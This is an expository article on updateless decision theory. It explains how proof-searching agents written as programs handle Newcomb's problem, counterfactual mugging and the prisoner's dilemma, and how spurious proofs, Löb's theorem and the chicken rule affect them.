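# Proving the utility of an agent's output in updateless decision theory

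## Agents and worlds written as programs

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents that others can copy or predict. Wei Dai introduced it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site Less Wrong. The theory treats an agent as a computer program whose choice determines what the program returns wherever it runs. The agent weighs its options using the probabilities it held before it observed anything. Later writers tried to turn this into an algorithm exact enough to analyse. In one attempt, the agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I output this, the utility is that", where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own preferences. This method handles several old puzzles, but it fails in a simple game in which two copies of an agent see different things, because the output of one copy does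 not determine the utility. The problem is fixed if the agent instead proves the utility of a plan that covers every possible observation.

The standard way to make a decision is to list the available actions, work out the utility each would bring, and take the best. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that the second step becomes unclear when the agent is a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment. Such an agent will take exactly one action, so asking what would have happened under another means asking about a world in which a fixed procedure returns something it does not return. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the same difficulty by contrasting Alexei, who acts on his universe from outside and observes the result, with Emmy, who is part of hers. Emmy is smaller than her universe, so she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of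 it, and it is unclear what "choosing" means for her.

The problem is concrete when two copies of the same deterministic program play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, values an action by what it causes, so it varies one player's action and holds the other's fixed. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. Many philosophers defend this result because neither player's action can affect the other's. But the calculation includes cases that cannot occur, such as one copy cooperating while the other defects. The alternative is to vary the output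 of the algorithm that both players run, an idea that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky and, independently, to Wolfgang Spohn.

A convenient way to do this is to write the whole situation as one program. In the version of Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a world program, world(), takes no input, calls the agent program, agent(), at every point where something depends on what the agent does, and returns the resulting utility. Newcomb's problem makes a good example. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take a second box with $1,000 as well. With 1 for "take one box" and 2 for "take both", the situation looks like this:

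```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    action = agent()
    closed_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    extra = 1000 if action == 2 else 0
    return closed_box + extra
```

The prediction and the action are two calls to the same program, so they always return the same value. world() returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and 1,000 if agent() returns 2.

A program without inputs has one fixed value, which the agent cannot change. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, argues that the agent usually cannot work out in advance what world() returns, even though it has the code. It also cannot work out in advance whether some statements about its own output, such as "agent() = 1", are true, but it makes them true or false by what it returns. If it returns 1, whatever "agent() = 1" implies about the world is also true. On this account, the agent chooses by running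 the computation that settles which of these statements is true, and no alternative world has to exist for it to do so.

For the program above, the agent could simply replace each call of agent() with a candidate action, run the result, and keep the best candidate. A reply in the discussion under Slepnev's post concedes that his own method adds little in such cases. But substitution fails when the predictor runs different code. In Nesov's variant, the prediction comes from agent2(), a program that provably returns the same output as agent() but does not otherwise resemble it. Replacing only the visible calls of agent() would leave the prediction unchanged, which repeats the causal theorist's error, so the agent has to infer for itself where its output matters.

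### Dai's original theory

In Dai's formulation, which he later called UDT1, the agent is a program that takes an observation x, a string representing all of its memories and sensory data, and returns an output a. The direct consequence of this choice is that every program that calls the agent on x receives a. The choice also has logical consequences for other programs, such as one that always returns the same thing as the agent or one that returns only the first bit of the agent's output. The physical universe can count as a program of this sort, with the agent somewhere inside it.

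The theory also needs a list of world programs P₁, P₂, and so on, since the agent may be unsure which program describes its universe, or may care about several. Each program has a set of possible execution histories, which are records of how a run might go. A utility function U assigns a number to each combination E of histories, one per program. If the value of events in one program does not depend on events in another, U reduces to a weight for each program and a utility for each of its histories.

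What connects outputs to histories is a module that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition". The agent cannot foresee every logical consequence of returning a, so the module supplies probabilities. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a function M(x, a, E): the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if the agent returned a on observation x. For each x and a these probabilities sum to 1. The value of an output is then

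$$EU_x(a)=\sum_{E} M(x,a,E)\,U(E)$$

and the agent returns the output with the highest value. Dai regarded even the use of expected utility here as a placeholder until somebody worked out how to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

The theory is called "updateless" because the agent never revises the weights of the world programs in response to x during this procedure. The standard illustration is Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a trustworthy being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. An agent that updates on this result stops considering the heads case, sees only a loss of $100, and refuses to pay.

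UDT1 keeps both cases at weight ½. In Dai's version of the problem, the agent starts with $100. If it pays on tails, it ends with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way, so paying is better by $4,950 on average. The heads case still counts because it contains Omega's prediction of the agent's output on tails. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) summarises the rule as maximising unconditional expected utility.

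Some readers of the mugging problem were not persuaded, and one of them invented No-mega, who gives money to exactly those who would refuse Omega. This objection is weaker than it first seems, but it shows how much the answer depends on the prior weights. Another reader calculated the case with a prize of 10 and a price of 1. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a disposition to pay is worth 4.5(1 − p) and one to refuse is worth 10p, so paying is better as long as p is below 9/29.

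An updateless agent still uses evidence. Dai describes an agent that watches balls being drawn one at a time from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red, and it receives a logarithmic score for accuracy. It gets the best average score over all drawing orders by stating the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. Bayesian updating gives the same probabilities, but the agent reaches them by maximising its average score, without a separate updating step.

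### Outputs and policies

An output is what the agent returns on one observation. A policy is a complete mapping from observations to outputs. With two possible observations, 1 and 2, and two possible outputs, A and B, there are four policies:

| Policy | Output on observation 1 | Output on observation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A |
| AB | A | B |
| BA | B | A |
| BB | B | B |

An agent that receives observation 1 and returns A could be following either policy AA or policy AB, which differ only in their output for observation 2. In general, n outputs and m observations give nᵐ policies, so two outputs and ten observations give 1,024.

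Dai's formal rule compares outputs for the observation received rather than whole policies. The difference does not matter in counterfactual mugging, because the agent acts on a single observation and its output there is its whole policy. For the urn problem, where the difference does matter, Dai suggests a brute-force method that departs from his formal rule. The agent generates random functions from drawing histories to predictions and scores each function as a whole, which amounts to comparing policies. His later correction, UDT1.1, makes comparing policies the formal rule.

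### Proof in place of intuition

Every choice a UDT1 agent makes depends on M, its intuition module, and Dai does not say how M works. In his program for counterfactual mugging, the theory's showcase example, Omega's prediction comes from a subroutine whose code he leaves out. He assumes that M will connect the agent's output to the prediction by "a sufficiently large margin". Paying costs $100 in one case and can gain $10,000 in the other, and the two cases have equal weight, so the agent pays if M calculates that paying raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. An agent whose module puts the increase at two points will pay, while one whose module puts it at zero will refuse. Both agents follow UDT1, so the theory alone does not determine whether an agent pays.

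Accuracy is too weak a requirement for the module, because a comment under Slepnev's post shows that an accurate module can still lead an agent to a bad output. Suppose world() returns 1000 if the agent outputs 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose also that the module assigns high confidence to two statements, "if agent() = 1 then world() = 1" and "if agent() = 2 then world() = 5". An agent that relies on the module outputs 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true. The first is true because in logic an "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, and the agent did not output 1.

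Slepnev replaced the module M with a search for formal proofs. This makes the theory definite, though it does not remove every trap of this kind. The agent's code, the world's code and a set of axioms determine which statements about utility have proofs, so anyone can work out what the agent will do in a toy problem. If the agent does badly, that result is a theorem about the agent and cannot be attributed to an unlucky choice of M.

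A formal system T consists of a language, a set of axioms and a set of rules of inference. A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. T is usually Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can express facts about programs because numbers can encode both code and computations.

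T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, because everything follows from a contradiction. T is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. The two properties are easy to mix up, and Slepnev (2011) corrected "inconsistent" to "unsound" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* after a reader noticed the slip. If T proves that an agent will not output 1, and the agent does output 1, then T is unsound. T would be inconsistent only if it also proved that the agent does output 1.

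One more result is indispensable. Löb's theorem, which holds for Peano arithmetic and similar systems, states:

> If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Löb's theorem is, roughly, that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. Consider an agent that returns 1 if T proves "agent() = 1" and returns 2 otherwise. (A program can refer to its own code by standard techniques, and we can imagine a device that correctly answers whether a proof exists.) The agent returns 1, although either output looks stable at first, since a proof would lead to 1 and the absence of a proof to 2. T can prove from the code that if T proves "agent() = 1", then agent() = 1, so by Löb's theorem T proves "agent() = 1".

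Löb's theorem also implies that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves that it never proves "0 = 1". Then T also proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", since an "if–then" statement with a false first part is true. Löb's theorem, with "0 = 1" as P, then gives a proof of "0 = 1" in T, so T is inconsistent.

An agent that relies on proofs can fail when it cannot prove an exact utility for each action. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), listed an open problem in which action A pays $5 and action B pays $10, with an extra $1 in either case if anyone ever proves Peano arithmetic inconsistent. B is plainly better, but Peano arithmetic cannot rule out the extra dollar, so his algorithm, which looked for one exact utility per action, could not handle the case. Nesov answered that the agent could instead prove that A yields $5 or $6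 and B yields $10 or $11, and compare those ranges. Thirteen years later, Dai reviewed Slepnev's list and judged the other four problems still open, but was unsure about this one.

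## How an agent proves what its output is worth

Slepnev's algorithm in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* works with statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u", where a is an action and u is a number. Such a statement is a utility implication. Nesov's name for it is "moral argument", since, as he explains in *Controlling Constant Programs*, an agent that proves statements of this kind is justified in taking the action they favour. The agent has the code of world() and its own code, and it does the following:

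```
def agent():
    found = empty list
    for each proof in T up to the length limit:
        if the proof ends in "agent() = a implies world() = u":
            add (a, u) to found
    return the action a listed with the largest u
```

The agent checks every proof up to the length limit before it chooses, so the order of the proofs does not matter. It always finishes because there are only finitely many such proofs. Two such agents in a prisoner's dilemma would not call each other forever, as one reader worried they would, because each agent only looks for proofs about world() and itself and never runs either. If the agent finds no utility implication, Slepnev suggests that it could return a random action or zero.

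This program would take far too long to run. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100, and formal proofs of even simple facts are longer than 100 symbols. Slepnev agreed that the method is "completely impractical" and offered it as an account of what choosing could mean for a deterministic program. The limit is also arbitrary, and in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* he called it a "magic constant" because the world program alone does not determine how large it should be.

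### Newcomb's problem, line by line

Newcomb's problem can be written in four lines if the two calls to the agent are placed directly in the conditions. As before, 1 means "take one box" and 2 means "take both".

```
1  def world():
2      closed_box = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
3      extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
4      return closed_box + extra
```

To prove a utility implication, T assumes the premise and works through the program:

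| Line | Assuming agent() = 1 | Assuming agent() = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The condition holds, so closed_box = 1,000,000 | The condition fails, so closed_box = 0 |
| 3 | The condition fails, so extra = 0 | The condition holds, so extra = 1,000 |
| 4 | world() = 1,000,000 | world() = 1,000 |

If a statement can be derived from an assumption, then it can be proved that the assumption implies the statement. T therefore proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000".

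Neither derivation uses the agent's code. In both, "agent()" stands for some fixed number, so the same steps would be valid for any other program of that name. This keeps the two proofs short, even though the agent's code describes an enormous search. Given a reasonable search limit, the agent finds both implications, compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, and returns 1, so world() returns 1,000,000.

### Why false premises do no harm

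The agent returns 1, so "agent() = 2" was false from the start. One of the two implications the agent compares therefore has a false premise, which makes it true whatever number is in its conclusion. It is not obvious that an agent can safely choose on this basis, and Slepnev himself called the reason "very weird".

This is because only the implication for the returned action has to be informative, and the agent makes its premise true by returning that action. If T is sound, the implication is true, so world() returns the value given in the implication. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* uses this to show that a related agent, which looks for proofs that world() is at least u, takes one box. The argument also works for exact values. The search finds 1,000,000 for action 1, so the largest number on its list is at least 1,000,000. The agent returns the action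 listed with the largest number, and by soundness world() returns that number. But world() returns 1,000,000 or more only if agent() = 1. The agent therefore returns 1, whatever it may have proved about action 2.

One reader objected to Slepnev's phrase "false premises", and the objection seems right. The agent assumes "agent() = 2" only within a derivation and never asserts it. It keeps only the implication, which is true, so no contradiction enters T.

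### Why each action has one provable utility

The argument from soundness shows that the agent does well in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't explain why the list looks like a sensible comparison. In principle, the search could find dozens of true implications for action 2, each with a different utility.

Suppose that T proves a utility of 2,000 for action 2, in addition to the 1,000 that follows from the world program. T can then continue:

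1. agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000.
2. agent() = 2 implies world() = 2,000.
3. agent() = 2 implies 1,000 = 2,000.
4. agent() ≠ 2.
5. agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000.

Line 4 holds because a statement that implies something false is itself false. Line 5 holds because if T refutes a premise, it can prove every implication from that premise. Any other number would work in place of the billion.

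If line 5 lies within the length limit, the agent finds it, prefers a billion to a million, and returns 2. T has then proved "agent() ≠ 2" about an agent that returns 2. T can verify any finite computation step by step, including the agent's run, so it also proves "agent() = 2" and is inconsistent as well as unsound. Therefore, if T is consistent, no proof of line 2 is short enough to leave room for the remaining lines. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) uses the same step for agents written as arithmetical formulas. If two different utilities for cooperating are provable, there is a proof that the agent does not cooperate, and a suitable consistency assumption rules out such a proof.

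The returned action cannot have two provable utilities either. Two such utilities would give a proof of "agent() ≠ 1", but T can verify by computation that agent() = 1. So in Newcomb's problem, the list contains 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. The one exception is a proof about action 2 that barely fits under the limit, leaving the agent no room to extend it. By the soundness argument, even such a proof cannot add a utility to the list that would make the agent choose action 2.

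As a result, Nesov says, consequences "appear consistent". The agent that takes one box can prove, without meeting a contradiction, that taking two would give 1,000, even though world() = 1,000 is incompatible with the code of the agent and the world. According to a comment under Slepnev's post, the argument shows only that the agent gets the utility it proved for the action it takes. It does not show, in any similar sense, what would have happened under the other action, and that question has no clear meaning here apart from its role in the algorithm.

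The protection depends on the agent completing its search. An agent that stops at the first utility it finds for each action can be misled by a spurious proof, which is a valid proof that taking an action implies a certain utility, where the implication is true only because the agent does not take that action.

The method also depends on the agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives a version of the algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks each action against each outcome, and returns the first action that provably implies the outcome. The paper then applies the algorithm to a different program, which always returns Low, in an environment where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that this program does not return Med, and therefore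 that returning Med implies a payoff of 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it recommends Med. This error cannot occur when the algorithm evaluates its own output, because if it returned Med on the basis of a proof that it does not return Med, Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

### Why the agent cannot use this argument itself

A reader of Slepnev's post noticed an apparent gap. The agent looks at every proof up to the limit, so it might also find the uniqueness argument. It would then prove that 1,000,000 and 1,000 are the only utilities on its list, that it will therefore return 1, and that agent() ≠ 2. From there it could prove that action 2 is worth a billion, and it would return 2.

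The same reader also found the answer, which is that the uniqueness argument assumes T is consistent, and by Löb's theorem a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. A comment in the same discussion illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent has proved "if I cooperate, I get 5" and "if I defect, I get 2". The agent still cannot prove that it will cooperate, because an inconsistent T might also prove "if I defect, I get 42", in which case the agent would defect, and T cannot rule this out. People who analyse the agent can prove that it will cooperate, because they reason outside T and can assume that T is consistent, or prove it in a stronger system such as set theory.

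Another way to prove "agent() = 1" in T is to trace the agent's entire search and confirm what it returns. That proof has to go through every candidate proof up to the limit, so it is far too long for the agent to find. A shorter proof would not help either. A commenter under Nesov's post pointed out that if an agent proves that it takes some action, and has enough room left to extend the proof, it will go on to prove a huge utility for some other action and take that one instead.

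The agent can still act without predicting its own choice. Its code turns a list of implications into an output, and no axiom or theorem has to state what that output will be. Another reader tried to supply such an axiom: if action a implies utility u, action b implies utility v, and u is greater than v, then the agent does not take b. In Newcomb's problem this gives agent() ≠ 2. Because agent() = 2 is now false, "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000" is true, and the axiom then gives agent() ≠ 1. Since the agent must return 1 or 2, T is inconsistent. Someone concluded in reply that the rules leading from arguments to actions should not be part of the theory in which the agent looks for arguments. The axiom applies to every true implication, whereas the agent's code responds only to those its search finds.

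### Dependence that the agent infers

So far, the agent's name has stood in the world program wherever its output mattered. In Nesov's variant, the equivalent program agent2() makes the prediction, so line 2 becomes

```
2      closed_box = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
```

while line 3 still calls agent(). If T had nothing further to go on, the assumption agent() = 1 would give extra = 0 and leave closed_box open, so T could prove only that world() is 0 or 1,000,000. From agent() = 2 it could prove only that world() is 1,000 or 1,001,000. The search would find no exact utility for either action.

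A proof of "agent2() = agent()" supplies the missing step. From the assumption agent() = 2, T derives agent2() = 2 and then, as in the original table, world() = 1,000. The proof doesn't have to establish what either program returns. For example, if agent2() is the agent's code with renamed variables and rearranged steps, T can prove the two equal by matching them part by part. The agent then finds the same two implications as before and takes one box.

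In the discussion under Slepnev's post, Nesov extends the idea to a case where the prediction and the action come from two differently written programs, neither of which the agent recognises as its own code. The world program then doesn't mention the agent, but the agent still controls the result if it can prove that both programs return what it returns. Nesov concludes that the problem statement should not include the world's dependence on the agent, because the agent has to reconstruct that dependence anyway and an explicit one can mislead. For example, if the world program takes the agent's action as an input, one might vary only that input and forget agent2(). His remedy is to replace the input with agent() and treat the whole as a program without inputs.

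Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, expresses the same structure without programs. He uses four arithmetical sentences: A is true if the agent takes one box, P if the predictor expects it to, B1 if the agent gets the $1,000, and B2 if it gets the $1,000,000. The world consists of three equivalences:

$$P\leftrightarrow A,\qquad B_1\leftrightarrow\neg A,\qquad B_2\leftrightarrow P$$

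The agent tries the outcomes from most to least valuable. It cannot prove that either action yields both sums, because A makes B1 false, while not-A makes P false, which makes B2 false. It can prove that A yields the $1,000,000 alone, so it makes A true. The predictor is a separate sentence, P, and the agent's output affects B2 only because P is equivalent to A.

In a proof search, finding a proof about the outcome includes locating the agent in the situation. Soares and Fallenstein count this as an advantage over the main alternative, which is to draw a graph with one node for the agent's algorithm and vary that node's value. Whoever draws the graph must first recognise every copy of the algorithm, even one written in a different programming language or in deliberately obscure code.

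The method needs a proof, within the limit, that the programs return the same value. If they do but no proof is short enough, the agent misses the connection. Requiring a proof also keeps the agent from assuming connections that don't exist. If agent2() is just the instruction "return 1", for example, the closed box is full whichever action the agent takes. T then proves 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,001,000 for action 2, and the agent correctly takes both boxes.

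### When the output fixes the utility

The search succeeds under a definite condition: the output named in the premise, together with the world program, must fix the utility. In symbols, for every action a there must be a number u such that

$$T\vdash\;\bigl(\text{agent}()=a\;\rightarrow\;\text{world}()=u\bigr)$$

with a proof that lies within the length limit. (The sign ⊢ means "proves".) The variant with agent2() meets this condition only because T can prove that the two programs agree.

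The condition holds whenever the world program depends on the agent only through calls to agent() and the rest of the program is a computation that halts. The world program then has the form world() = f(agent()), where f is a fixed function from actions to utilities. For each action a, T can prove the value of f(a), and so can prove "agent() = a implies world() = f(a)". If the limit is long enough for all these proofs, the agent's choice is optimal. The largest number u* on its list is at least as large as every f(a). The agent returns the action a* listed with u*, so by soundness world() = u*. Since world() also equals f(a*), f(a*) = u*, and no other action gives a higher utility.

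The prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs has this form, because both moves are the value of agent(). Cooperating implies a payoff of 2 and defecting implies a payoff of 1. The payoffs 3 and 0 require the two calls to return different values, so the world program yields no proof of either. Soares and Fallenstein's version starts with the outcome 3, finds no proof that either move implies it, then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating implies it, and cooperates.

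The form f(agent()) also requires that only the agent's output affects the result. One commenter distinguished worlds that examine how the agent reached its answer, worlds that analyse the handwriting in a written answer, and worlds that use only the number. Slepnev's claim covers only the last kind. If world() inspects the agent's code or measures its running time, it can be written to penalize any particular design, so no agent does well in every such world.

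In Newcomb's problem and the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, world() calls the agent without any input. A reader commenting on Nesov's post asked whether world() could pass the agent something, such as a number identifying each player. The two calls would then be agent(1) and agent(2). They run the same code but may return different values, so an assumption about what agent(1) returns need not determine what agent(2) returns or the utility, which depends on both.

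## Valid proofs that mislead the agent

A proof search can go wrong even when every call to the agent is the same. The standard example is a world program with no predictor and no second player:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

T can prove from this code alone that output 1 implies a utility of 5 and that output 2 implies a utility of 10. An agent that finds both proofs returns 2. This is the 5-and-10 problem, often described as a choice between $5 and $10.

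But suppose the agent stops searching once it has one utility for each output, and the first proof it finds about output 2 ends in "agent() = 2 implies world() = 0". It compares 5 with 0 and returns 1. The premise "agent() = 2" is now false, so the implication is true. T can also prove the implication by tracing the agent's run to show that agent() = 1, which means that agent() = 2 implies anything. The proof was valid, T is still sound, and the agent gets the 5 it expected.

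If T is sound, a spurious proof can harm the agent only by understating the value of a good action, which leads the agent to reject it. A spurious proof cannot lead the agent to take a bad action by overstating its value, because the agent gets the utility it proved for the action it takes.

In the discussion under *Decision Theory* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), Abram Demski compares the agent above with a person who knows that she will take the $10. She may believe something absurd about taking the $5, for instance that she would have to be blind to do it. This does her no harm, because she takes the $10 anyway. The agent's absurd belief is about taking the $10, and it keeps the agent from taking the money.

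### Where spurious proofs come from

It may seem that T could prove "agent() = 2 implies world() = 0" only after the agent had already chosen output 1. Löb's theorem removes this obstacle. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes an agent that goes through the possible utilities for each output in a fixed order. It asks a provability oracle, an idealised device that answers correctly whether T proves a given statement, about each utility in turn, and it stores the first one that T proves. Suppose the agent tries 5 first for output 1 and 0 first for output 2. T can then reason as follows:

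1. Suppose T proves agent() = 1.
2. Then T proves agent() ≠ 2, and therefore "agent() = 2 implies world() = 0".
3. The agent tries 0 first for output 2, so it stores 0. For output 1 it stores 5.
4. The agent returns 1.

This is a proof in T of "if T proves agent() = 1, then agent() = 1". By Löb's theorem, T proves agent() = 1, and since T is sound, the agent returns 1.

The argument depends on step 3, which uses facts about the search order that are provable in T. If the agent tried 0 first for output 1 and 10 first for output 2, the same argument with the outputs exchanged would prove agent() = 2. Benson-Tilsen shows that for each output the agent stores either the true utility or the one it tries first. His main theorem implies that the agent gets 5 exactly when the utility it tries first for output 2 is lower than both 5 and the utility it tries first for output 1.

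Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, according to Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Slepnev turned the worry into a definite failure by giving the agent a malicious assistant. The agent asks a separate program for a proof, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. Slightly simplified, the agent looks like this:

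```
def agent():
    proof = searcher()
    if proof is a valid proof that some action a is best:
        return a
    decide by other means
```

A proof that a is best must establish, for some u, that agent() = a implies world() = u and that any other output implies at most u. The world program is still the one that returns 5 or 10. Let X be the statement that output 1 is best:

> agent() = 1 implies world() = 5, and agent() ≠ 1 implies world() ≤ 5.

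The searcher goes through possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, which it hands over. X and the searcher's code refer to each other, which the standard techniques for self-reference allow.

X is provable in T, even though it looks false because output 2 yields 10. To see why, suppose T proves X. The searcher then finds a proof, the agent checks it and returns 1, and world() returns 5. This makes the first half of X true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, T proves X, so the searcher finds a proof and the agent gets 5.

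Checking the proof does not protect the agent, because the proof is valid. Slepnev concludes that UDT cannot rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, which also rules out an arbitrary choice of Dai's intuition module. The problem can arise even if the searcher is not malicious. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it returns 10. The intended proof about output 2 must then include that calculation, while the spurious proof for output 1 does not need it and stays about as short as before. A searcher that tries to save time by starting with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action.

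### A generous length limit

Slepnev's original algorithm avoids the trap because it checks every proof up to its length limit before comparing utilities. If the limit is high enough to include the intended proofs, the list pairs output 2 with a utility of 10, so by the soundness argument the agent gets at least 10.

The limit is hard to choose. One that suffices for the short 5-and-10 program may be too small once the long calculation is added, and the agent may then find a spurious proof but not the intended one. The programmer therefore has to guess a suitable limit for each world. Removing the limit doesn't help, because an agent that checks every proof never finishes, and one that stops at the first proof for each action can again be misled by a spurious proof.

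A better solution would be a rule that separates spurious implications from serious ones. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader suggested rejecting an implication if its shortest proof refutes the premise or proves the conclusion outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such rule by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Correct behaviour would then depend on the order in which proofs appear, and nobody knew how to reason about that order in general.

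The same reader suggested trusting implications that T can prove without knowing anything about the agent's code. This handles the 5-and-10 problem but would reject too many implications in other problems, including Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent has to use its own code to recognise that the predictor runs an equivalent program.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov found a different defence, which makes spurious proofs impossible instead of trying to recognise them. If T proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes it at once. He had worked this out in April 2011, in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In December, after Slepnev had posted a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov noticed that the two ideas fit together. Slepnev's version has three steps:

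```
def agent():
    # Step 1: play chicken
    for each action a:
        if T proves "agent() ≠ a":
            return a
    # Step 2: find a utility for every action
    for each action a:
        find u such that T proves "agent() = a implies world() = u"
        if no such u exists:
            give up
    # Step 3: choose
    return the action with the largest u
```

The oracle answers the questions in steps 1 and 2, so no length limit is necessary. A reader objected that no oracle can answer questions about programs that call the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only whether a proof in T exists, and that the argument works even if T assumes very little about the oracle, for example only that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

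Two lemmas show that this agent returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, which means that it takes one box.

*Lemma 1. T proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000".*

The line-by-line derivation given for the earlier agent still works, because it does not use the agent's code.

*Lemma 2. If T is sound, T proves no other utility for either action.*

Suppose T proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 42". Together with Lemma 1, this gives "agent() = 1 implies 42 = 1,000,000", so T proves agent() ≠ 1. By Step 1, either the agent returns 1, or it has already returned 2 because T also proves agent() ≠ 2. In both cases the agent has taken an action that T proved it would not take, so T is unsound. The same argument works for any other number and for action 2.

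If T is sound, step 1 never produces an action. In Newcomb's problem, step 2 finds utilities of 1,000,000 and 1,000, and step 3 returns 1. A program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem, but this agent's code works for many different world programs. In the 5-and-10 problem, a proof that output 2 implies utility 0 would combine with the intended proof to give agent() ≠ 2. The agent would then return 2, contradicting that result, so a sound T cannot prove that output 2 implies utility 0.

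The rule also breaks the loop in Benson-Tilsen's example. There, a proof of agent() = 1 gave a proof of agent() ≠ 2, which led the agent to return 1. Now a proof of agent() ≠ 2 makes the agent return 2, unless T also refutes output 1 and the agent checks output 1 first. T can no longer infer "agent() = 1" from "T proves agent() = 1", so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

Another reader thought the result contradicted itself, because if we can prove that the agent takes one box, we can prove that it does not take two, and the rule should then make it take two. But the rule applies only to proofs in T, and this proof, like the uniqueness argument for the earlier agent, relies on an assumption about T that T cannot prove.

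### What the oracle model achieves and what it costs

The oracle model precisely defines "optimal" for a deterministic agent inside a deterministic world. If T proves a utility for every action, the agent returns the action with the highest proven utility, and no arbitrary constant affects the result. Optimality is relative to T, because a different formal system might prove utilities that T cannot. According to Slepnev, the agent's choice is determined, but the oracle prevents T from proving this, so every action remains open within T.

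Nobody can run this program, because its oracle has to decide whether any given statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic, and no algorithm can do that. The model defines good choice for a class of problems, and a practical agent could at best approximate it.

The model also needs a provable utility for every action, and the agent gives up if even one is missing. One reader proposed changing step 2 to assign 0 to any action without a provable utility and then take the best action as usual. Slepnev agreed that this would work but did not want to call the result optimal. He wrote that worlds without the necessary proofs often come from non-symmetric multiplayer games, and he did not want to suggest that he had a good solution for those.

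### Searching without a fixed limit

A few months later Slepnev, with some help from Nesov, built an agent that needs neither an oracle nor a fixed limit. It works like this:

1. Search through proofs until at least one utility implication has turned up for each action. Let L be the length of the longest proof found.
2. Search all proofs shorter than f(L) for one of the form "agent() ≠ a", where f is a fast-growing function such as 10^L. If there is one, return a.
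3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

The agent takes the first utilities it finds and then defends them against competing ones. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose step 1 finds a proof of "agent() = 2 implies world() = 0". L is probably larger than the length of the world program, since a proof has to state what it proves. The intended proof that output 2 implies 10 is only moderately long, so it fits easily within 10^L, along with the few extra lines that combine the two implications into agent() ≠ 2. Step 2 finds that refutation, and the agent returns 2, which makes the refutation false. Since a sound T cannot prove something false, step 1 cannot have found the spurious proof.

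For L = 100, the second search covers proofs of up to 10^100 symbols, far more than seems necessary. A limit of L + 1 would already stop spurious proofs that first refute an action and then derive a utility from the refutation. But a second, conflicting utility could then have a proof only slightly longer than the first utility's, leaving little reason to treat the first as the natural one. With a limit of 10^L, any conflicting utility needs an exponentially longer proof. Slepnev thought L + 1 would probably work in practice, but used 10^L partly for reassurance and partly because it makes the agent easier to analyse.

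Unlike the oracle agent, this program can in principle run on an ordinary computer, and it finishes whenever every action has a provable utility. But its guarantee depends on the form of the world program. If the intended proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one, the second search ends too soon to expose the conflict. Rewriting a world program in an equivalent form can cause this. Slepnev accepted this because programs that return the same value count as equivalent but can still pose different decision problems.

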